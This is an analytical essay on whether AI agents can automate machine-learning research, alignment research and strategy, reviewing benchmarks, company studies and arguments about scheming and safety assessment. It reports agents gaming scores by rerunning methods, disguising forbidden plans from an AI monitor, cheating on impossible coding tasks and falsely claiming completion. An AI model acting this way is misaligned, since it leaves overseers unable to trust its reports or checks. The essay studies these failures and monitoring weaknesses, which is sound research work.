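### Choosing experiments when someone supplies the score

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) seems to point the other way. It measures what Jaffe and Sherburn call experimental research taste, the ability to choose good experiments for a given problem and draw the right conclusions from them. The model being tested only describes an experiment in words. A fixed coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 writes the code and runs the experiment, and the model then reads the report and decides what to try next. This continues until the experiments have used 40 hours on one powerful graphics processor or 120 hours have passed.

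The researchers keep the eight tasks secret so that no model can train on them. In an example task that they wrote but did not use, the goal is to choose 500 million tokens of training text from a messy pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, so that a small model trained on them predicts clean text as well as possible. At least two human experts attempted each task with the same coding agent and budget, and the best attempt became the baseline for that task. The 24 experts had recent experience at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

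The main measure is a ratio:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time, to reach the same score

If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it probably beats the experts, but by how much is uncertain. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

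The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of the time taken, have doubled only about every 15 months. Much of the recent progress has therefore come from reaching good solutions sooner, and less from finding far better ones.

Jaffe and Sherburn also sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by how new they were, using four classes: *tuned* (a known recipe with adjusted settings), *composed* (known parts in a new combination), *modified* (at least one known part with a changed structure) and *invented* (at least one part that is not in the literature). No submission was classed as invented, and neither was any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs.

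None of the experts' submissions was invented either, so this is not good evidence for the ceiling argument. About 72% of them were composed, 20% tuned and 8% modified. Invention was evidently not needed to do well in 40 hours of computing, so we can't judge from this comparison whether AI or the experts would be better at it.

Two other findings are consistent with the rejected papers. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The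 experts never had to work without a score, so it's unclear whether people would have coped better.

### What agents finish inside the companies

Benchmarks leave out most of the work in a real laboratory. The best figures on that work come from OpenAI. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, the company estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, without help, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

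Serving code is ordinary engineering that needs no new concepts, so a *conceptual gap* can't easily explain the low figure. The work could still be *shifted*, since little of OpenAI's internal code can have been in public training text. The overall success rate also depends on which tasks researchers choose to give the agents. It will rise if researchers have learned which tasks suit the agents, even if the agents stay the same, and it will understate the agents' progress if researchers have started giving them harder tasks.

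A 46% success rate is very useful for single tasks but far too low for research autonomy. If failures were independent and nobody repaired them, five such tasks in a row would all succeed only about 2% of the time. An agent can repair some of its own failures, but only if it notices them.

The companies also describe larger pieces of work. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* (The Decoder) reports that Sol did this from a fairly vague prompt. According to the same article, Anthropic said in June that Claude can handle incremental work between major paradigm shifts, and that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. But counting decisions can be misleading because some matter more than others. In the work that led to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, Alpöge's most important contribution was deciding where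 to look.

Running more experiments does not necessarily mean running better ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company had also made more computing power available. Outside the companies, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Epoch tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

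### A list of failures from January

In January 2026 Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra published *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, an account of four attempts to have AI agents write a machine-learning paper from start to finish. Three failed while the agents were implementing or evaluating their ideas. The fourth produced a paper that was good enough for an experimental conference for AI authors. Trehan and Chopra listed six recurring failures, and later work has overtaken some of them:

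| Failure listed in January | Later evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Falling back on whatever was usual in the training data | Weaker in newer models, but still there |
| Drifting from the plan when implementation gets hard | Mostly overtaken: agents did all the engineering for Kirgis and colleagues |
| Losing track of context in long tasks | Still there in July: both agents forgot rules about page limits and exploration time |
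| Declaring success despite obvious failure | Mixed: frank negative results in the two rejected papers, inflated ones in Epoch's test |
| Knowing too little about the field | Largely overtaken: both reviewers praised the literature reviews |
| Poor taste in designing experiments | Overtaken where someone supplies a score, but not in open-ended work |

The first failure is that agents tend to choose a common method over a better but rarer one. It matters most for the ceiling argument because it results directly from the training distribution. *InnovatorBench* by Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar overreliance on templates in models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, and Sol's reworking of older methods in Epoch's test looks like the same tendency.

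But the habit seems to be weakening. In TasteVal, most of the least efficient runs were tuned recipes, while most runs at least half as efficient as the expert's were combinations. Submissions rarely changed the structure of a known part before GPT-5.6 Sol. This fits a failure of the shifted kind, in which the better method is in the training data but rare.

### Novelty, judgement or persistence

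The successful models were newer, which explains part of the difference between these studies. But Claude Opus 4.8 took part in both kinds of test. It wrote both rejected papers, which were clear rejections, yet it was roughly level with the best experts when it chose the experiments in TasteVal, with a multiplier of 0.84 (interval 0.45 to 1.78). In TasteVal it received a precise problem and a reliable score after each experiment, while for the papers it received only a question.

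Novelty explains less of this than it would have to for the ceiling argument to hold. The agents' first ideas for the two papers resembled the experts', and Fable 5 failed to match SDPO even when it had the paper. However, none of these tests required a really deep idea, and such ideas matter. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* separates shallow improvements from deep ones in the contest to train a small language model quickly. One deep improvement was Muon, a method humans invented for updating a model's parameters, which cut training time by 21%. By contrast, when an AI system produced a program for graphics processors that ran over 15% faster than the best human versions, the experts who had set the task described its strategy as "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". Nobody has shown that an agent could have invented Muon, and Epoch's result is a reason to doubt that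 last summer's models could have.

The agents persisted with revising a weak paper when they should have gone back to a discarded idea. Some stopped with half their budget unspent, but a general lack of persistence doesn't seem to be the reason. Sol spent its budget far too quickly, and one of the Opus 4.8 agents went through ten rounds of review and revision. Models have also been very persistent in mathematics, which helped to disprove Erdős's unit distance conjecture. It is harder to know when to persist with an experiment than with an unfinished proof, because an agent with a disappointing result has to decide whether the idea was bad or the test was too small.

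This makes a fairly specific kind of judgement the best explanation of the three. The models could often see what was wrong. The AI reviewers listed the main flaws in the papers, and both models in Epoch's test recognized that their reruns would inflate their scores. But they were bad at acting on such knowledge by running a larger test, abandoning a direction or reporting a failure plainly. Where a good scoring measure exists, models don't have to make many of these decisions themselves, so machine-learning research fits the view that checking sets the limit better than the view that novelty does. Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators disagree about the cause, and some would call it a lack of creativity. They could be right, since the evidence covers only two papers and one training method.

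If poor judgement is the problem, developers might be able to improve it through training. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers could supply the rewards for reinforcement learning, since the agents' own reviewer never recommended accepting the weak papers. But a reviewer that rejects everything wouldn't have recommended them either. Giving the same reviewer the two human papers would be a simple way to test whether it can tell good papers from weak ones.

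## Alignment research

In machine-learning research, agents did worst when nobody gave them a reliable score, and much of alignment research has no such score. Alignment research also has its own difficulty, which is determining whether AI systems more capable than any that exist today would do what their developers intend. Developers need the answer before they rely on such a system, so they have to infer it from experiments on weaker ones, which means generalizing from one distribution to another.

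The future system is a *shifted* case relative to the available evidence, not to the training data of the model doing the research, so human researchers face the same problem. They can't solve it by giving a powerful system a real opportunity to seize power and watching what it does. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), replies that people often predict behaviour they have never tested. He can be confident that Bob wouldn't stab him with a butcher knife, even if he has never handed Bob one. That prediction is sound, but it draws on experience of many other people with knives, and nobody has comparable experience of superintelligences with an opportunity to take over.

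### Three ways to check research

Carlsmith sorts alignment research by how people can check it:

- *Empirical* work makes claims that experiments can test. For example, researchers trained a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning, and found that it still cheated but hid the intentions.
- *Formal* work consists of mathematics and logic, which people can check step by step.
- *Conceptual* work leaves people with nothing to do but think and argue about it. Examples include working out how a future system might go wrong, and deciding whether a body of evidence is enough to call it safe.

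"Conceptual" means something different here than in "conceptual gap". Einstein's theory of relativity crossed a conceptual gap, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research, because physicists could check it with mathematics and measurements. Choosing between two familiar safety plans could be conceptual research even if it required no new concept.

Carlsmith worries most about automating conceptual alignment research, because people have a poor record of judging conceptual work in philosophy, politics and forecasting. Alignment researchers have the same trouble. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that people spent ten years arguing over whether to believe Yudkowsky or fellow alignment researcher Paul Christiano and could not work out who was right, although both were honest.

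His plan is to automate the empirical and formal work first, then use large amounts of it to learn when people can trust AI systems with the rest. In one kind of experiment, one AI system argues for a true answer and another for a false one, and researchers test whether a judge who knows nothing about the subject picks the true one. In another, researchers plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether people can find them with AI help. They could also train a model on physics problems of difficulty 1 and test it on difficulty 2, for evidence of how it would do at difficulty 3, which they cannot grade.

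In response to the concern that using AI for alignment research is circular, Carlsmith points out that engineers might not have to do much physics to build an AI system that does physics. Still, some conceptual questions will never have known answers to check an AI system's work against. In a later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he writes that AI systems will face philosophical questions that people cannot answer for them.

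A more immediate objection is that people already need conceptual judgement to know what an experiment measures. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that even routine safety testing involves choosing which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret what the model did. A model that passes an honesty test after training may have become honest, or it may have learned what honesty tests look like. A second experiment could help distinguish the two, but someone would have to interpret that too. Similarly, the physics experiment supports a prediction about difficulty 3 only if the step from 2 to 3 resembles the step from 1 to 2.

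Carlsmith partly accepts this. He says any case for the safety of an automated researcher has to combine different kinds of evidence, which is itself a conceptual task. He hopes the first such systems will need little enough conceptual work that people can do most of it. If he is right, the objection does not defeat the plan, but a conceptual mistake could still enter at the empirical stage, where people may not be looking for one.

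### How honest work could produce a misleading safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people assess the next. Each round produces an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the risk looks low enough, developers deploy the new agent, which then helps assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be catastrophically wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

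They start from tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge badly in systematic ways. An agent that learns such tasks from human verdicts will learn the errors in those verdicts too. Human researchers also make mistakes on these tasks, but Bowkis and colleagues give four main reasons why agents' mistakes would be harder to catch:

1. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will mostly be ones that people miss.
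2. Agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is a test.
3. Agents may produce arguments that people cannot follow.
4. Agents that share weights and training data will tend to make the same mistakes.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose an agent's early papers contain 90 mistakes that a reviewer would catch and 10 that a reviewer would miss. Training that penalizes only the mistakes reviewers catch might reduce the 90 to 5 and leave the 10 alone. The papers would then contain 15 mistakes instead of 100, but reviewers would miss two thirds of them, compared with a tenth before. The research would have improved, but people may see how few mistakes the reviewer finds and trust the papers more than they should. It would be worse if the agent learned to disguise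 mistakes that reviewers would otherwise catch, which Bowkis and colleagues also think possible.

The fourth reason matters most when researchers combine many results. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of scheming, and researchers give it ten tests. An agent that isn't scheming passes every test, while a scheming agent passes each one half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so an agent that passes them all is very probably safe.

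Now suppose that all the tests rely on the assumption that the agent can't tell when it is being tested, and that there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false. If it is false, a scheming agent passes everything. The probability that an agent is scheming after it has passed every test is then:

| Tests passed | If the tests are independent | If they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
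| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9.1% |

Someone who treats the ten tests as independent will underestimate the risk by a factor of more than ninety, even though each test was reported accurately. More tests of the same kind would barely reduce the risk, much as extra attempts do not make up for an imperfect checker. Only a direct check of the assumption, or a test that does not depend on it, would lower the risk much further.

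In most sciences, later work eventually exposes mistakes that researchers share. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on that, because developers might deploy a dangerous agent before anyone finds the mistake. One remedy is to train agents on tasks that people can grade and hope that the skill carries over to tasks that they can't. Another is to break a hard judgement into easier ones, for example through debates between AI systems. But existing methods of this kind don't include a way to combine the easier judgements when they are probabilities that depend on one another.

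The argument, which is itself conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense, is persuasive about what could happen but doesn't establish how likely that outcome is. The second and fourth reasons also partly conflict. If agents' mistakes differ from people's, a safety assessment that relies on both agents and people should contain fewer shared mistakes than one that relies on either alone.

The evidence about current models is mixed. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished such a task 29% of the time. But Bowkis and colleagues say that people can catch many of these errors fairly easily.

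A direct test would be to give safety researchers faulty AI-written work without telling them and count the faults they find. The blog post *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposed an experiment like this, but its author now thinks it mostly would not work in its original form. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar test, in which one team has an AI system hide errors in a set of papers and another team looks for them with AI help.

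### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

AI agents already do alignment research that benchmarks can score. Anthropic reported a first study, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, in April 2026, in which Claude looked for ways to use weak models to teach stronger ones. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's broader study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, followed in August. In that study, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models, mostly one kind at a time.

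For each kind of behaviour, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each described a proposed training method in a short paper before seeing any results. If an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the trained model, and all five agents could see the result. The agents could not use benchmark questions as training data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

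As in Epoch's test, the score on each benchmark was the share of a gap that a method closed, in this case the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which punishes uneven results. Shares of 80%, 80% and 10% have an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of only 40%. The best methods achieved the following:

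| Behaviour | What the model does wrong | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Games a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Answers harmful requests that are cleverly disguised | 67% |
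| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

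High scores on the practice benchmarks could mean only that the agents had learned to beat those benchmarks, so Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark for each behaviour from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. Some were quite different from the practice benchmarks, such as the one for prompt injection, which tested a model that was using software tools. Others were closer, such as the one for power seeking, which used new games from the same collection. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They almost always did better than the untrained model in Petri, an audit in which one AI system invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another scores the conversation. When the agents practised on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

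These are real successes on shifted cases, but the shifts are small compared with the one that matters most for alignment. The largest model in the hidden-benchmark tests had about 14 billion parameters and was far weaker than the agents training it.

For all ten behaviours, the methods also lowered scores on a test of following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Chen and colleagues say their check could miss a fall of up to about 11 to 13 points, so it ruled out a collapse in ability but not a moderate loss. They later made their claims more accurate by changing the title to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* and saying in the abstract that the methods "largely" preserve general capability.

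### Whether the agents' ideas were new

The agents mostly refined published methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used one known technique, training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. But human experts were not clearly more original. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours per idea. AI judges rated the novelty of the human ideas at 36 out of 100 for sycophancy and 41 for power seeking, compared with 39 and 42 for the agents' winning methods. For deception, the best human idea and the best AI idea were both based on training the model to give the same answer with or without pressure.

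In another experiment, the agents could test only ideas that an AI judge found surprising. The novelty of the winning methods rose to 64 for sycophancy and 66 for power seeking, and their benchmark scores were at least as good as before. In the Petri audits, the new method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. The agents could produce less obvious ideas when they had to, at least as judged by other AI systems, but more novel ideas were not reliably better.

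The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours for which people proposed one, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because the agents could revise their methods after seeing scores and the people could not. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it is partly inflated by luck. Anthropic reports that on deception, agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while six human proposals averaged 20%. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one, so much of the difference between the averages comes from weak human proposals that nobody had a chance to improve.

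Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 that did not, and found no clear difference. But Alpöge's choice of direction seems to have been essential in the work on the Riemann hypothesis. One likely reason for this contrast is that the benchmarks in Chen's study already defined the agents' goal, and the literature contained a good way to reach it.

### What the experiment left out

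Chen and colleagues chose behaviours that benchmarks can measure, partly because Bowkis and colleagues had warned about tasks that people judge badly. Chen and colleagues also note that some failures are too rare or too new for anyone to have written a benchmark for them, that their study doesn't show whether the improvements would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, and that benchmarks and audits don't necessarily predict how a model will behave in real use. Anthropic describes the same difficulty in its investigation of incidents involving Claude Mythos 5, where it could not find a single root cause for the model's biased reasoning.

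One part of the study comes closer to the real problem, because a weaker model had to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried over 50 solutions, and the best one closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But the two models were nearly equal in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index. Petri also produced both the score Sonnet was trying to raise and the score Chen and colleagues reported, so this part had no independent test.

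The monitoring has a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In two thirds of these cases, agents reran an unchanged method to try for a lucky score, as in Epoch's test in the previous section. In eight cases, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. None of the 39 became a reported result. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the cases of cheating, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran and scored the Petri audits of the small models. Systems this closely related could miss the same problems, which is the fourth reason on Bowkis and colleagues' list. The 2.4% is therefore a minimum, and a comparison with monitors from another company would help show how much the Claude models missed.

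### Too novel, or too hard to judge

People who doubt that AI can take over alignment research may believe that the work is too novel for models or that nobody can judge the results well enough to rely on them, and either claim could be true without the other.

The August study bears mainly on the first claim, and is evidence against it for failures that people already understand. Agents found methods that worked, and they relied on existing ideas much as the human experts did. The study provides little evidence about problems that need a new concept, because none of the ten behaviours clearly needed one. The rejected paper on data shift is only weak evidence on the other side, because its reviewer objected more to the agent's reasoning than to its lack of new ideas.

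The study offers almost no evidence on the second claim, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose tasks with scores. The case for the claim rests mostly on arguments by Carlsmith and by Bowkis and colleagues, and on the long record of human disagreement about questions nobody can test. Experts did catch the bad reasoning in the rejected papers, which is mildly reassuring, but they had spent months on the same questions.

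Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that could help separate the two claims. Researchers could give agents a question from a completed project whose results appeared after the agents' training ended, and have people who don't know the results review the answers. Mostly wrong answers would favor the first claim, while a mix of good and bad answers that reviewers couldn't tell apart would favor the second. This test requires projects whose answers eventually became known, and those might be easier to judge than the questions that matter most.

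If the second claim is right, better models will not necessarily help. Training might make agents much better at new problems, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' work to become harder to check as the experiments grow more elaborate. People would then have reason to withhold research autonomy even from an agent whose alignment research was always correct, because they could not reliably tell that it was.

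## Strategy: one-off decisions with late feedback

In strategy, as in alignment research, people often have to act before they can find out whether they are right. A strategist chooses a course of action in a situation that will not recur, against others who adapt, and learns the results late. If a car maker builds a battery factory, for example, rivals may respond by cutting prices or building their own, the profits or losses will take years to appear, and nobody can rerun those years without the factory.

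People get little practice at one-off strategic decisions. A chief executive who makes one every two years makes 20 in a 40-year career. If each decision is simply right or wrong, someone with a 60% chance of being right will get about 12 right, but someone who tosses a coin will do at least that well about a quarter of the time, so even a whole career may not reveal whether a strategist has any skill. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. This made it unclear what their expertise amounted to.

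### Beliefs that run ahead of the evidence

In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), the management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argue that AI is the wrong kind of system for strategy because it forms its beliefs in proportion to its data, all of which come from the past. Strategists, they say, act on a theory of how something could work, even if current evidence contradicts it, and use the theory to come up with experiments that produce new evidence. Felin and Holweg call this mismatch between belief and existing evidence a data-belief asymmetry.

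Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no bird heavier than 50 pounds can fly, and concluded that people could not fly either. The astronomer Simon Newcomb and the physicist Lord Kelvin agreed that human flight was impossible. The aviation pioneer Otto Lilienthal died after a crash in 1896. In 1903 Samuel Langley's flying machine failed in public, and the New York Times estimated that success would take between one and ten million years. The Wright brothers flew nine weeks after Langley's failure.

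Felin and Holweg argue that anyone who relied on this evidence and on the scientific authorities would have dismissed flight as a delusion. The Wrights instead asked why earlier attempts had failed, and decided they had to solve three problems: lift, propulsion and steering. They then knew which data to look for. They paid little attention to the weight of birds but studied how birds position their wings in a turn. They also built a wind tunnel, tested many wing shapes and found that some of Lilienthal's figures overestimated lift.

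Felin and Holweg conclude that prediction from existing data is useful for routine decisions but not for the most important ones. They add that competitors who all use the same prediction machine will reach similar conclusions, so none will gain an advantage.

The example is better evidence that LeConte chose the wrong data than that the Wrights defied the evidence. Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides before the crash, which was good evidence that wings could carry a person. Acting on an unlikely idea also doesn't require believing it against the evidence. If an attempt has a 5% chance of success, and success would be worth 100 times the cost, the attempt is worth five times its cost on average. A forecaster whose beliefs matched the evidence exactly could recommend it while expecting it to fail. Thinking of the attempt, and of experiments that would improve its chances, is harder, and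 Felin and Holweg's argument is stronger on this point.

They admit they picked an example in which the unpopular belief turned out to be right. They also say it is hard to tell beforehand whether such a belief is delusional or ahead of its time.

### What other strategy scholars replied

In March 2026 the journal Strategy Science, which had published the article, printed a debate called *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026). Felipe Csaszar of the University of Michigan replied that people, too, learn only from past experience. He argued that AI doesn't have to think as people do, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) warns that merely pointing out how AI differs from human thought may lead people to underestimate it.

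Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School pointed out that the Wrights built on 30 years of aviation research and failure, and said that most strategy recombines existing knowledge. Felin answered that recombination alone does not explain why anyone tries one combination out of a vast number of possible ones. That objection is fair, but it also applies to people, who can use a theory of flight to narrow the search but still have to find the theory.

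Felin also restated the original argument in terms close to the ceiling argument, saying that anything genuinely new in strategy is "out of distribution" for a system trained on historical data. Every future business decision is *unseen*, but most, such as a merger or a price cut, resemble many earlier ones. Felin's argument applies only to decisions that cross a *conceptual gap*, which are much rarer.

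As evidence, Felin cites Ranke-4B, a set of models that researchers in Zurich trained on text from before various dates between 1913 and 1946. According to Felin, these models reproduce the dominant beliefs of their time and can't form new theories. But like talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, they are too weak for this to prove much. OpenAI's much stronger model went against the dominant belief when it disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, though it could prove it was right, which a strategist usually can't.

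Csaszar thinks the main obstacle is the lack of a clear measure of success, and wants researchers to build tests that would let AI learn strategy. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who also took part in the debate, doubts this will work for the biggest decisions. A model might learn from the results of past marketing campaigns, but when a decision depends on innovation, it isn't clear what the correct answers in its training data would be.

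### Picking ventures

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested one part of strategy, the ability to judge which ventures will do well. They chose 30 American technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter in autumn 2025. All had started after the models' training ended, and nobody yet knew how much they would raise.

GPT-5 wrote an anonymous summary of about 500 words for each project. Each of 19 models then compared every project with every other, in both orders, and predicted which would raise more money. Between them, 346 managers made the same 870 comparisons, and three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on camera without any technology.

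| Who ranked the projects | Correlation with the actual ranking | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Chance | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The last column compares the money raised by each evaluator's five highest-ranked projects with the money raised by the actual top five. By this measure the managers did about as well as the good models, although their overall ranking was barely better than chance. A single project raised $481,926, over a third of the total for all 30, so the result depended heavily on spotting one or two big successes.

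Gemini's lead over the best investor is also uncertain. Csaszar and colleagues report a p-value of 0.063, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and Gemini was the best of 19 models. The three investors were MBA students or recent graduates, not leading venture capitalists. The study is good evidence that the best models can match or beat such investors at this task. But the results came within weeks, no competitor responded to anyone's choice, and a project succeeded by appealing to many people straight away. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the success of a novel business model in an emerging industry may be quite different.

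*Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025) found that people were better than GPT-4 at a related skill, choosing past cases that really resembled the problem at hand. That apparent advantage may already have disappeared, since Csaszar and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found the opposite for language models.

### Forecasting events after the training cutoff

The forecasting site Metaculus has compared AI systems with professional forecasters since 2024, using questions whose answers nobody yet knows. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average score of a team of bots against a team of professionals. A score of zero means that they did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals won:

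| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were really better (p = 0.935), but four of the ten each beat every bot.

Other tests give similar results. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. In August, bots held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus tournament, including first. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but wrote only a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best people. Most of the leading AI forecasters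 are specialised systems. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them.

A strategist also has to predict what would happen under different choices. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Experts told Alexander that AI was probably still behind the best human forecasters on such questions.

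Even a correct conditional forecast can be a poor guide to action. Suppose companies that cut prices usually lose sales over the following year, because they tend to cut prices when demand is already falling. A forecaster could predict the loss correctly without knowing whether the price cut helped. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

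Forecasts of AI progress are the closest thing to a test of how forecasters do when the past is a poor guide. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI's agents solved one in September. One miss is weak evidence, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But Alexander says that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and in this case the human forecasters did no better than the AI ones.

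### Running a simulated battery company

In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) had 34 models run a company in a business-school teaching simulation. Over eight periods, the player divides a research budget between an established battery technology, which brings in about 80% of revenue at the start, and a new one. Allen and McDonald disguised the names so that models would not recognise the exercise, and compared the models' results with those of 249 MBA students. The score combined total profit, total revenue and final revenue from the new technology.

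OpenAI's o3-mini did best, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all four beat the students' average. But newer and generally stronger models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below the students. These newer models tended to invest too much in the established business and too little in the new one.

This looks like the backward-looking bias that Felin and Holweg describe, but it isn't unique to AI. Clayton Christensen, one of the simulation's designers, famously argued that well-run companies make the same mistake. The newer models also tended to make large profits, so their low scores partly reflect how heavily the scoring weights growth. Models from early 2025 did well, so the weakness is unlikely to be a fixed limit of language models. The results also predate the models of late 2026, so they are weak evidence about how current models would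 do.

The simulation includes delayed results and choices that are hard to reverse, which the Kickstarter test lacks. But its market follows rules its designers wrote, whereas real competitors can do things no designer thought of. Felin and Holweg accept that AI already plays some board games extremely well, including games with negotiation, alliances and deception. Adaptive opponents alone are therefore not an obstacle, though a system can practise a board game many times under fixed rules.

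### Decisions without precedents

None of these tests contains a truly unprecedented situation. Kickstarter has hosted thousands of technology projects, most forecasting questions closely resemble earlier ones, and the lesson of the simulation is well known. There is little evidence about how either people or AI handle unprecedented decisions.

Felin cites one study that suggests a human advantage. In it, venture capitalists who adopted tools such as machine learning and predictive analytics invested more in the kinds of company that had succeeded before. They were less likely to back the unusual ventures that became rare, very large successes. Missing those successes matters because a few of them can bring in most of a fund's profits. But investors who back more unusual ventures will usually have more unusual failures too, so the missed successes alone don't show which investors had better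 judgement. The tools may also have had little in common with current language models.

The story of the Wrights has the same weakness. Langley also believed in powered flight when most scientists did not, and his machine failed. To know whether people are good at such bets, we would need to count everyone who defied expert opinion, including those whose ideas failed.

In an introduction to the journal's debate, also titled *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the editors predict that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure, rather than where the deepest reasoning is required. If so, companies will learn least about how AI performs on the decisions that Felin and Holweg care about most.

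A more direct test would start with ventures that most judges reject. Human strategists and models would each select a few as wrongly rejected and explain what would have to be true for those ventures to succeed. Researchers would publish the selections in advance and count both failures and successes. Large successes are rare and can take a decade to appear, so the test would need hundreds of ventures, and the models tested would be long out of date by the time the results came in.
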